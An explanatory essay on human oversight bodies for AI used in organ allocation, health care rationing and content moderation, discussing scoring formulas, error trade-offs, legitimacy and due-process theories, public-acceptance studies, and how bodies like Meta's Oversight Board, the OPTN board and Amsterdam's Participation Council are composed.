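# Human oversight bodies for AI that allocates public resources or moderates speech: legitimacy, due process and accountability

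## What do these AI systems decide, and what is an oversight body for?

An oversight body for AI is a standing group, separate from the people who run an AI system, with a mandate to review the system's decisions, its rules or both. Some are multi-stakeholder, meaning their members come from several groups with an interest in the outcome, such as patients or users, professionals, the operator and the general public.

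In health care, the decisions concern scarce resources. Becker's *Regulatory Gap in Health Tech* gives the example of a hospital that uses predictions of which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate to decide who gets a ventilator. Transplant agencies rank patients by score. Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, is testing AI in prior authorization (the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment) through a programme called WISeR. On social media, the decisions concern which posts and accounts stay online. Machines now make most of these decisions, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* by the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta set up to review moderation on its platforms.

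Arguments about oversight bodies usually concern legitimacy, due process and accountability. A body is legitimate if people have reason to accept its decisions even when those decisions go against them. Due process entitles a person to notice, reasons, a chance to respond and an impartial decision-maker, before or after an adverse decision. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can ask questions and impose consequences.

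### From data to a decision

A scoring system uses facts about a person or a post to estimate some quantity, then acts on the resulting score. It may act whenever the score is above a threshold, or it may rank cases and handle the highest scores first.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for "care management", a programme of extra nursing time and appointments for people with complex illness. The tool used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year to predict the cost of their care. At the hospital studied, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for enrolment automatically. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital sent the case to their own doctor with some background data and asked whether the programme would help. Scores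 below the 55th percentile led to no action.

The developers used cost as a stand-in for need. Cost understates Black patients' need, because the US health system spends less on them than on equally sick White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. So the developers had already decided a good deal about who would get help when they chose what to predict, before anyone set a threshold.

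Many scores also contain weights, which fix how much each factor counts. The US score for donor lungs is a convenient example because its weights are public. As HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* explains (HRSA is the federal agency that oversees US transplantation), each of eight attributes gets a rating *r* between 0 and 100%, and the score is a weighted sum:

Score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈

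Expected survival without a transplant and expected survival after one carry 23.6111 points each. Being under 18 at registration carries 18.8889 points, and a short distance between the hospitals carries up to 15. Four other attributes, including height and blood type, carry 4.7222 each. The patient with the most points for a given pair of lungs gets the first offer, with no threshold to meet. If that patient's doctors decline, the offer goes to the next patient.

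The rating scales also reflect choices. Under HRSA's urgency formula, a patient gains about 2.5 points when their expected survival over the next year without a transplant falls from 300 days to 200, and about 6 points when it falls from 200 days to 100. HRSA explains that the policy uses this curve to magnify differences among the patients for whom waiting is most dangerous. A linear scale would have been just as easy to compute and would have ranked some patients differently.

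In moderation, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) typically estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. The platform then leaves the post up, takes it down or sends it to a person. One of the Oversight Board's earliest cases began when a classifier trained to find nudity removed an Instagram picture about the symptoms of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs showed uncovered nipples. Meta generally prohibits these, but its rules make an exception for medical and educational posts, and the picture had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese. This was a wrongful removal, in which the system takes down speech that the rules allow. The opposite error is a missed violation, as when Meta's systems left up a Polish Facebook post that showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag and referred, in coded language, to curtains "that hang themselves".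 In health care, the equivalent of a wrongful removal is a wrongful denial, in which the system refuses a resource that the rules allow.

Moving a classifier's decision threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 posts in a batch of 10,000 break a rule. With a strict threshold for removal, the platform removes 150 posts, 140 of them rightly, so it wrongly removes 10 and misses 60 violations. With a looser threshold, it removes 230 posts, 185 of them rightly, so it wrongly removes 45 and misses 15 violations. A better classifier would reduce both errors, but with any given classifier, somebody has to decide how many wrongful removals to accept for each additional violation caught.

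Meta's moderation errors look much more common as a share of the content it acts on than as a share of everything users post. Meta's *Precision* defines precision as the share of content the company acted on that broke its rules. In the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven or twelve was a mistake by the company's own count. A few months earlier, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) had put wrongful removals at under 0.1% of all content users produced in a quarter. Both figures can be true because users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of a hundred billion is a hundred million. Neither figure counts missed violations, which Meta tracks through "prevalence", an estimate of how much of what people view breaks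 the rules.

### Formulas, statistical models and language models

"AI" here covers quite different kinds of system. Some are fixed formulas. Anyone who has the ratings and the published weights can calculate an overall lung score with a calculator. Simple moderation rules, such as one that flags every post containing a certain word, also belong in this group. Platforms mix these rules with other methods. X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes a combination of heuristics and machine learning.

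A statistical model gets its weights from past cases. In the UK, most adults waiting for a liver are scored by how much longer they can expect to live with the particular liver on offer than without it. Allen, Taylor and colleagues built the two survival models behind this score from the national transplant registry, as described in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The score uses 16 facts about the recipient and 6 about the donor, according to *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) by NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs organ allocation in the UK. People chose the goal and the list of facts, but the weight of each fact, such as the patient's blood sodium, comes from fitting the models to the records. The line between formula and model is blurry in practice. For example, the two most heavily weighted terms in the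 American lung formula are model predictions.

The operator of a language-model reviewer gives it the written rule and the post or medical file, and it returns a judgement, often with a written reason. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in its enforcement against nudity on Facebook, where the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. The company is now moving towards what it calls "AI-first enforcement". Such a system has no short table of weights that the operator could publish. Its judgements depend heavily on how the operator words the instructions and which test cases it uses before switching the system on.

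These differences affect how easily an outsider can find out why a case was decided as it was, but they don't remove the need to ask. People chose the aim of the lung formula, the liver model and the language model, the information each one counts and the point at which it acts, and other people are harmed when the result is wrong. Publishing a formula makes it easier to argue about a weight of 18.8889 for children, but it doesn't show that the weight is right.

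### How organs differ from posts

A liver given to one patient is unavailable to everyone else on the waiting list. More than 11,000 people in the United States were waiting for a liver in July 2022, according to the *Final Results Memo* (2023) of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that writes US allocation policy. There were fewer livers than patients, so any rule that moves one patient up the list moves another down, and an appeal after the operation cannot bring the organ back. The trade-off is less direct in insurance, where approving one person's scan takes nothing from any identifiable person, although someone still has to pay for it.

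Restoring one user's post does not require removing another's. Moderating speech is difficult because the two possible errors hurt different people. A wrongful removal silences the speaker and deprives an audience of the post, while a missed violation may harm the person the post attacks. Moderating quickly makes this conflict worse. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes removing violations quickly and avoiding "false positives" (wrongful removals) as goals the company has to balance. For certain posts, Meta adds rounds of review.

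The legal setting also differs, because health allocators are often public bodies. A US government agency that denies someone a benefit must respect constitutional guarantees of due process and equal protection, and people in the UK can challenge NHSBT through judicial review. The division isn't strict, since private hospitals and insurers buy the same prediction tools.

Platforms are mostly private companies. In the United States, the First Amendment restrains the government but not private companies such as Meta, so a user whose post is removed must generally rely on the company's own terms or on a statute. The European Union has such a statute, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires platforms to justify each decision to remove or restrict content in a "statement of reasons". *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes how these statements go into a public database that the European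 Commission runs. Online services must also publish data on their moderation at least once a year, and the largest platforms twice a year, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?* (Enarsson, 2025) concludes that EU rules in effect demand a mix of automation and human oversight but seldom state outright that a person must supply the context.

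### Where human judgement comes in

A case reviewer is a person inside the process who checks individual AI outputs before or after they take effect. One example is the doctor who receives a referral based on the care-management score. Meta uses case reviewers for posts that its technology cannot easily classify, and prioritizes those posts by how severe the possible harm is, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. In transplantation, the case reviewer is the recipient's surgeon, who decides whether to accept an organ offered through the ranking.

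An appeal body decides an individual case again after someone complains. The Oversight Board does this for Meta's platforms. In the EU, users can also turn to out-of-court dispute settlement bodies, which are private and certified by national regulators under Article 21 of the DSA. The Lung Review Board has a similar role in lung transplantation. On request, it can approve an exception for a patient whom the standard score does not fit, even if no automated system has rejected that patient.

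Other bodies set or audit the rules. They carry out systemic review, which means examining a system's rules, error rates and effects on groups instead of single cases. The UK's Liver Advisory Group works at this level by writing the policy for offering livers. A transplant centre has 45 minutes to answer an offer, which is too little time to convene a committee, so the group has to make its judgements beforehand and write them into the policy.

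The faults a person can notice depend largely on which cases they see. A case reviewer sees the cases that the system passes on, and an appeal body sees the people who complain. Neither would easily have found the fault in the care-management score. A patient below the cut-off had little reason to suspect anything, and the tool applied its threshold as its designers intended, so there was no wrongful denial to appeal. Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing the scores and health records of nearly 50,000 patients.

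Some bodies work at more than one level. After the breast cancer case, the Oversight Board advised Meta to get better at detecting text laid over images. Meta changed its systems, and over 30 days in 2023 the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 pieces of content that the systems would previously have removed.

### Advisory and binding powers

An oversight body's power is binding when the operator must carry out its decision, and advisory when the operator may decline, perhaps after giving reasons in public. The Oversight Board has both kinds of power. Meta has committed to following the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The Board's policy recommendations and longer policy opinions are advisory, though Meta publicly answers every recommendation. In its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta says it expects one such opinion to provide "guidance"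 on Community Notes, its crowd-sourced moderation tool.

A body's name can mislead about whether its decisions are binding. Transplant centres have to follow the Liver Advisory Group's policy once a second NHSBT group has approved it, and NHSBT deals with centres that don't. In the American system, the OPTN Board of Directors adopts the lung weights. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* shows that an exception approved by the Lung Review Board counts towards the patient's points.

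| Body | Field | Who created it | What it reviews | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTN Board of Directors | Organs, US | The national transplant network, which Congress provided for in 1984 | Allocation rules, including the weights in the lung score | Yes, its policy fixes how the score works |
| Lung Review Board | Organs, US | OPTN | Requests for an exception for one patient | Yes, an approved exception changes the patient's points |
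| Liver Advisory Group | Organs, UK | NHSBT | Rules for offering livers | Yes, once a second NHSBT group approves the policy |
| Oversight Board | Speech, Meta's platforms | Meta | Individual moderation decisions and the policies behind them | Case rulings bind; policy recommendations do not |
| Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies | Speech, EU | Private founders, with certification from national regulators under the DSA | Moderation decisions that users dispute | No |

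## What would make people accept the body's decisions?

A binding ruling settles what the operator must do, but the people who lose may still think it wrong, sometimes with good reason. In an invented example, Anna and Ben both need a liver transplant. Anna will probably die within a month without one and would gain one year from it. Ben can wait a year and would gain four years. Most countries give priority to the patient at greatest risk of dying soon, according to Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, and that rule favours Anna. A rule based on years gained, like the UK's, favours Ben. Better data wouldn't settle which rule to use, because two doctors can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether urgency or added years should count for more.

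People disagree about speech in the same way. For an experiment described below, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues collected 58 Facebook posts on subjects such as vaccination, protest and electoral fraud (*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, 2022). They asked 56 users whether each post should be removed, then kept nine of the most divisive. Opinions on these nine varied widely and centred on the midpoint of the scale, so many users would think a platform had made a mistake whichever way it decided.

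If careful people keep disagreeing about an outcome, the outcome can't persuade all of them to accept it. Theories of legitimacy therefore cover who took part in a decision and how they reached it, as well as the results. Whether people actually accept a decision is a matter of perceived legitimacy, which researchers measure with surveys and experiments. A body's perceived legitimacy can be higher or lower than its actual legitimacy.

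### Input, throughput and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the participation of the people a decision affects, and output legitimacy comes from solving their problems well. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between input and output: whether decision-makers are competent, open about what they do, answerable for it and willing to hear outside interests.

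The UK's policy for offering livers has input legitimacy to the extent that patients and the public had a say in choosing years of life gained as its aim. Its throughput legitimacy depends on how the Liver Advisory Group works, including whether it publishes its evidence, hears objections and follows its own procedure. Its output legitimacy depends on how many people die on the waiting list, how many years of life transplants add, and which patients benefit.

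In the Instagram breast cancer case, input legitimacy would depend on whether users had any part in writing Meta's nudity rule. Throughput legitimacy would depend on the notice the user received, the reasons Meta gave and the fairness of the Oversight Board's review. Output legitimacy would depend on whether medical pictures now stay up while pictures the rule forbids come down.

Scharpf's two kinds of legitimacy can partly make up for each other. People may put up with having little say in an organ policy that clearly saves lives. Schmidt argued that throughput doesn't work this way, because good procedure rarely rescues a failing policy, whereas corrupt or incompetent procedure can discredit one that works. If she is right, a review body can do a lot of damage by working badly, but even a good one can't make up for a bad allocation rule.

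Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum, which can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. When a patient challenges the liver policy through judicial review, NHSBT is the actor and the court is the forum. This fits Bovens's definition because the court can hear NHSBT's reasons, test them and strike the policy down. Meta's relationship with the Oversight Board fits it fully when the Board rules on a post, but only partly when the Board recommends a policy, because the main consequence for Meta of rejecting a recommendation is bad publicity.

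Bovens's definition also requires an actor who can answer questions, and a model can't be one, so the people who chose its aim and threshold have to answer for it. Rueda and colleagues worry that this becomes difficult when nobody can trace how the system reached its result, because each person involved can blame somebody else.

### Daniels and Sabin's four conditions

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a procedural answer, called accountability for reasonableness, for organisations that have to refuse some patients some treatments. Heinrichs lists its four conditions in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?* and says it has become one of the most important standards in the debate about fair allocation.

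The publicity condition requires an organisation to make its decisions to limit care, and its reasons for them, publicly accessible. People can't challenge a rule they don't know about, and an organisation that has stated its reasons openly will find it harder to treat similar patients differently. For a model, the useful disclosures are what it predicts, which facts it uses, where the threshold lies and why the operator chose them. If hospitals had announced that the care-management tool predicted spending, someone might have asked sooner whether spending was a fair measure of need.

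The relevance condition requires the reasons to explain how the organisation is trying to get value for money in meeting a defined population's varied health needs with limited resources. The reasons must also rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people would accept as relevant if they wanted terms they could justify to one another. The idea comes from the social contract tradition, in which anyone who limits another person's freedom owes that person a justification they can accept.

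Models make this condition harder to meet because a fact can be a good predictor without being a good reason. Heinrichs gives the example of NarxCare, an American system for detecting misuse of prescription drugs, which doctors began to consult when deciding whether to prescribe pain medication. Its predictors include how far patients travel for treatment and how they pay. A rural patient who drives a long way to a specialist therefore looks more likely to misuse drugs, but living far from a specialist is no reason to leave someone in pain.

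The appeal and revision condition requires ways to challenge decisions and resolve disputes, and chances to improve the policy when new evidence or arguments appear. Any general rule will fit some patients badly, and the people who write rules make mistakes. When the decision comes from a model, someone needs the authority to depart from the score, as the Lung Review Board does when it grants an exception. Someone also needs to be able to change the model, because correcting one patient's result doesn't fix the fault for later patients.

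Heinrichs suggests measuring part of this with "algorithmic recourse", a calculation of what a person would have to do, and how much effort it would take, to get a different result from a model. In a version by Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues, a model is fair between groups if this effort doesn't differ between them. It is fair to an individual if the effort would have been the same had that person belonged to a different protected group, such as another ethnic group. A hospital could use the measure to find out, before any patient complains, whether some patients would need more effort than others to get a different result.

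The enforcement condition requires regulation, either voluntary or public, to ensure that the organisation meets the other conditions. Otherwise an insurer could publish only flattering reasons and ignore expensive appeals. If a hospital buys its model from a company, the regulator will need access to test results and data that the hospital may not have.

Daniels and Sabin wrote for health care, and their conditions only partly fit content moderation. The EU provides for publicity through statements of reasons and for appeal through dispute settlement bodies. But a platform that removes a post isn't rationing a budget, so "value for money" has no obvious counterpart, and the relevant reasons would have to concern expression and harm.

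Critics have mostly objected to the relevance condition. Alex Friedman, whose argument Heinrichs summarises, pointed out that people who agree on which reasons count can still disagree just as stubbornly about how much each one counts. For example, fair-minded people could accept all eight attributes of the American lung score as relevant and still disagree about how many points to give children. Friedman added that people also disagree about which disagreements are reasonable. Someone who holds every life sacred may find it unreasonable even to debate whether that should matter.

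Gabriele Badano objected that the condition allows cost-effectiveness analysis, which adds up benefits across a population, when justice requires considering each person's interests. He would allow only principles that nobody could reject if everyone were sincerely looking for principles that others could not reject either. That standard protects individuals better, but it's hard to see which rule for Anna and Ben would meet it. Heinrichs sees both criticisms as reasons to amend the conditions rather than drop them.

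### Fair reasons with unequal effects

Research on algorithmic fairness has exposed a different weakness. The relevance condition applies to the reasons decision-makers use, but a rule can harm one group more than another even if everyone accepts its reasons and it never mentions the group. Heinrichs gives the example of an earlier US kidney transplant policy that aimed to get the most quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by health) from each kidney. Kidneys last longer when the tissue of donor and recipient matches closely, and most donors were White, so patients of colour received fewer transplants. Giving less weight to tissue matching would narrow the gap but yield fewer life-years overall. The policy did not include race, and fair-minded people could easily have endorsed its aim. The care-management tool had a similar fault.

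*Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) examines the equivalent problem in moderation, where the people who apply the rules may not resemble the people the rules protect. The researchers used a survey in which respondents judged how toxic each of 107,260 online comments was and whether it should be removed. They simulated teams of moderators with the make-up of groups that do such work, including Reddit's volunteers, drew a new team 2,000 times, and estimated how much toxicity each team would leave visible. They conclude that gaps in representation leave some groups less protected than others from comments those groups find toxic. The result comes from a simulation and concerns volunteer and community moderators more than professional staff, but it shows how moderators could each follow a defensible rule in good faith and still serve some users worse than others.

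Heinrichs replies that the conditions can still hold if decision-makers also measure how their criteria affect different groups before adopting them. The statistical tools that cause problems when used to make decisions can help with this. Obermeyer and colleagues, for instance, could measure the disparity in care management because a model had scored every patient. Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher whose proposal Heinrichs builds on, would have organisations explain in plain language which groups a model affects and how.

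Even with measurement, someone has to choose which measure of fairness to use. COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending to help judges with parole decisions, was equally accurate for different ethnic groups by one measure, but by another it was twice as likely to label people of colour as high risk when they went on to commit no offence. Wong proposes deciding through a political process which measure should govern. Heinrichs also concedes that what researchers think worth measuring can reflect who had a voice in the research.

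The objection seems right about the conditions as Daniels and Sabin wrote them. Their revision condition requires an organisation to respond to new evidence of unequal effects, but it doesn't require anyone to look for it. Adding a duty to measure these effects would fill this gap without changing the rest of the theory.

### Must a model be explainable?

Some models are so complex that even their developers can't explain why they produced a particular result. Rueda and colleagues argue that using such a model to allocate scarce treatment is procedurally unfair, and they use liver transplants as their example. A traditional urgency score, MELD, combines three laboratory measurements in a formula that a doctor can follow. Researchers have also built neural networks (models that learn complicated patterns from many past cases) to predict deaths within 90 days of a transplant. These can be more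 accurate, but they don't show how much each fact contributed to a prediction. Even if a developer leaves out a patient's occupation or ethnicity, the network may infer it from other facts. A patient who is passed over, and may die as a result, can't check whether this happened.

The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view. He points out that doctors have long prescribed aspirin and lithium without fully understanding how they work, because trials showed that they do. He thinks medicine should hold AI to the same standard, and that insisting on explanations could make decisions about patients less accurate. His comparison works better for diagnosis than for allocation, because patients don't compete with each other for lithium. A patient who loses a liver to someone else has reason to ask why the other person came first.

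Another reply separates the reasons for a policy from how a tool works. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, quotes one author who holds that justice in health care has never required full transparency about how medical tools work. It has required good reasons for decisions and opportunities to challenge them, and an organisation can often provide both without an explainable tool. On this view, NHSBT could meet the publicity condition by explaining why it predicts survival, how accurate the predictions are and for which patients they are less accurate. This is a persuasive answer for the policy, but it helps less with an individual appeal, because a patient who suspects an error needs to know which facts made the difference.

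The public seems closer to London's position. Rueda and colleagues cite work by Nussberger and colleagues in which people valued both accuracy and interpretability but tended to give up interpretability when the two conflicted over scarce medical treatment. In another study they cite, most members of citizens' juries preferred accuracy for kidney transplantation and explainability for criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues accept that opaque models can sometimes be justified. They are less concerned when a model only decides the order in which patients receive something everyone will eventually get than when some patients will go without. They also note that the conflict may ease, since developers have built some medical systems that are both accurate and explainable.

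### Does a fair procedure win people over?

The belief that fair procedures make people accept decisions comes largely from research on courts and the police. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, and about half of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities had acted fairly were more likely to regard them as legitimate, and people who regarded them as legitimate were more likely to obey the law. But as Pan and colleagues note, Tyler also found that many people judge legitimacy by whether they got the result they wanted.

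In a 1990 experiment with 179 undergraduates, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested how having a say affects people's sense of fairness. They set each student a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the target was set, others only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards, when it was too late to change the target, thought it fairer than those with no chance to speak did.

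Pan and colleagues studied this question in content moderation by showing 93 American Facebook users four decisions each. They attributed one decision to paid contractors, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of users. The posts and outcomes were chosen at random. Participants rated each process on satisfaction with the decision, trust, fairness, whether Facebook should keep using it and whether it should have the authority to decide. The combined score had a range of 20 points.

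Expert panels scored 1.8 points above the algorithm and 1.7 above the jury. Their lead of 1.0 over contractors was too small to rule out chance. Agreement with the decision mattered far more: going from full disagreement to full agreement raised the score by about 7.4 points, four times the largest gap between any two processes. Part of this link comes from how the researchers built the score, because one of its five questions was about satisfaction with the decision, but they found consistent results when they analysed each question separately. They also found no sign that expert panels softened the effect of disagreement more than the other processes did. Participants rated the panels somewhat higher overall, but still gave them lower scores for decisions they disliked.

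Impartiality wasn't enough to win many people's trust, either. When participants compared the processes, 51% called the algorithm the most impartial, but only 30% called it the most trustworthy and 34% called it the least trustworthy. Many doubted that it could understand context. Some who trusted it attached conditions, such as the right to appeal to a human.

*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, which held agreement constant. It asked 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023 to imagine that they disagreed with a decision about whether online content was "harmfully misleading". Each respondent then rated 20 possible decision-makers on a seven-point scale. The figures below are derived from the paper's statistical estimates. Except in the top row, the groups did not discuss cases, and the lay juries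 had three members who had not passed a test.

| Decision-maker | Average legitimacy rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Nationally representative jury of 30 who had passed a knowledge test and discussed the content | 4.2 |
| Experts on the subject | 4.2 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Journalists | 3.7 |
| Politically balanced jury | 3.6 |
| Nationally representative jury | 3.4 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.2 |
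| Computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| Head of the company | 2.8 |
| Coin flip | 2.8 |

People rated lay juries as highly as expert panels once Martel and colleagues enlarged the juries from three members to 30, required a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and let the members talk to each other. Going from 30 members to 3,000 made no further difference. Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, and Democrats did the reverse, so the same body may be more acceptable to one part of the public than to another. People rated an algorithm barely above a coin flip, but that was in 2023, before they had much experience of language models that explain their decisions in words, and opinion may have changed since.

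Procedure appears to matter more in this survey than in the experiment by Pan and colleagues. The gap between experts and the algorithm is about a fifth of the scale in the survey and a tenth in the experiment. The designs probably explain some of the difference. Martel and colleagues described juries to people without showing them any actual decisions, so people had little to react to except the procedure. Pan and colleagues showed people real posts, and people cared a great deal about what happened to the posts. The public also encounters an oversight body's rulings as decisions about a particular post or patient, so the experiment's less encouraging result is probably the better guide.

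In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues had 181 Americans vote on workplace policies, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then told every participant that the decision had gone against them. Some participants first explored a display of other people's predicted positions, with recordings of those people describing their experiences. Participants who used the display had 0.71 standard deviations more trust in the process than those who did not, a large effect, and their understanding of the decision was 0.77 higher. They also reported being more willing to go along with the result, but that effect was about half the size and statistically uncertain. Their views on the policies hardly changed.

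The gain in trust was much smaller, at about 0.2, for participants whom an AI had earlier interviewed for 45 minutes about their lives and opinions. The interview made people feel heard, but Fulay and colleagues suggest it may also have made them more invested and so more upset at losing. That possibility matters for an oversight body because a patient or user who appeals has usually invested a lot in the case.

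None of these experiments involved patients waiting for organs or users whose own posts had been removed, so they don't show how much a fair procedure would help such people accept a decision against them. Pan and colleagues deliberately studied bystanders, reasoning that an institution's standing depends on the general public. The experiments suggest that, among people with little at stake, procedure affects acceptance modestly and less than agreement with the outcome does.

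### Why people may accept a bad process

Fulay and colleagues rigged the display in their experiment. They fixed the outcome before anyone voted and, to make the announced result believable, chose in advance which people each participant would see. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. The researchers did this for experimental control and weren't testing whether they could manufacture trust, but participants who saw the selected crowd trusted the process more than those who saw nothing. A few began to doubt that the percentages were real. One of them said in a later interview that hearing their own recording had settled the doubt.

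An operator could get similar results without lying. Lind's students had a higher opinion of a procedure that let them speak after the decision, so a hearing can improve a body's reputation even if its members have already made up their minds. Pan and colleagues told participants almost nothing about who the experts were or who had picked them. Participants still rated the panel highest, although one asked what the experts' expertise was. People judge a procedure by the parts they can see, such as a chance to speak, a qualified panel and a courteous explanation. They usually can't see whether the reviewer has time to read the file or ever overrules the machine. This is one reason Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that human oversight can lend legitimacy to faulty systems.

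Openness can even reduce trust in a body that behaves well. Pan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may grow more sceptical of algorithms as they learn what algorithms can really do. An operator that publishes its error rates may therefore lose trust to a competitor that does not. Complaints and satisfaction surveys are also poor guides, because they capture only what people notice, and the patients whom the care-management tool passed over had little to notice.

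## Who should sit on the body, and how should they be chosen?

An oversight body's members determine much of what it notices. A statistician may ask which patients a developer used to test a model, while someone who has claimed benefits knows what a fraud investigation is like. Existing bodies follow roughly four approaches to membership, and some combine them.

| Model | Example | What it supplies | How it tends to fail |
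|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Duke Health's committee on clinical algorithms | Skill at finding technical and clinical faults | Members may treat questions of value as technical ones |
| Reserved seats | Board of the US transplant network | First-hand knowledge, with a vote attached | Professionals outnumber the patients |
| Selection by lot | Citizens' juries | Ordinary people with little stake in the result | The organiser sets the question and can ignore the answer |
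| Open participation | Community Notes | Far more people than a committee can hold | Agreement comes slowly or not at all |

### Expert panels

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has a committee that oversees the algorithms its staff develop or use. McCall's *Building Better Guardrails for Algorithmic Medicine* describes a group of specialists in AI, clinical practice, IT and regulation who advise developers from the earliest stages of a model.

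McCall also gives an example of the faults such people can find. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that a tool for warning hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed real cases and raised false alarms. Tools often fail like this because the patients in a clinic differ from those in the training data. A committee without clinical and statistical knowledge would struggle to notice that difference.

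Expertise helps less in deciding how many false alarms to accept for each extra case caught. Experts also built the care-management tool, and they used spending as a stand-in for need. McCall mentions no patient or public seat on Duke's committee. Both its chairs hold senior posts at Duke, so they have good access to data and developers but also review their colleagues' work.

### Reserved seats on the US transplant network

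The US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) reserves board seats for particular groups. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *The OPTN*, about half of the board must be transplant surgeons or physicians, and at least a quarter must be transplant candidates, recipients, organ donors or family members. The remaining seats go to groups including transplant hospitals, the organisations that recover organs from donors, and the general public. Patient and donor representatives may not work for those hospitals or organisations, but the board can waive this rule for up to half of these representatives. Each permanent committee needs only one patient, donor or relative.

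Patients therefore have voting representatives on the board, but they don't choose them. The network's members, which include every organ recovery organisation and most transplant hospitals, elect the board. In 2025 they voted on a slate of candidates that the US health secretary had approved, according to HRSA's *Strengthening Oversight to Improve Patient Outcomes*.

For many years the board also had a conflict of interest. Its members sat on the board of the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the contractor that ran the network, so they supervised an organisation they directed. UNOS began choosing its own board in March 2024. That July a new nonprofit was set up to serve as the network's board, as OPTN's *Revised Bylaws and Management and Membership Policies* (2024) explains. But the members and the election process stayed the same, and HRSA conceded that conflicts might remain. It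 then barred board members from working for the network's contractors or sitting on their boards, and called an election for an entirely new board.

In April 2025, before that election, eight patient and donor representatives resigned. According to *Important Update on OPTN Modernization BOD Resignations* (2025) by ASTS, a society of transplant surgeons, they complained in their letter that HRSA had not engaged with them and was replacing a public-private partnership with government control. AST, another professional society, quotes them as writing that their voices "go unheard".

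The federal rule let patient members stop the board from voting, but only by resigning, which gave them an influence they felt they had lacked as members. Their departure left the board short of the required quarter, and OPTN (2025) reported that it could not vote on anything until it had a quorum and met the rule again. Its nominating committee looked for replacements, partly among former board members.

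The new board took office in July 2025 with 34 members: 17 transplant doctors, nine patients, donors and relatives, and eight others, according to HRSA (2025). The nine patients, donors and relatives only just meet the minimum of a quarter of the board, so one vacancy among them would put it below that minimum.

### Affected people as advisers in Amsterdam

Amsterdam consulted the people its welfare-fraud model would affect, but gave them no vote. The city's caseworkers check each application for social assistance and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first check. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefit claims, and was trained on 3,400 past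 investigations (Pulitzer Center, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, 2025).

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory group of up to 15 people including benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff presented the model to the council in late 2021, and it was still unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. It also called the use of age discriminatory and, according to the city's research platform openresearch.amsterdam, objected that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without democratic control. The city dropped age and some other variables and continued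 the project.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that, in early tests, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. The city wanted these shares to be equal, so that no group bore more than its share of mistaken investigations. But among the people the model flagged, it was wrong more often about Dutch applicants (39.6%) than about the others (33.3%). Officials chose the first measure, although the people facing investigation had an obvious interest in the choice. The developers then changed how much weight past cases had in training until the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had largely closed.

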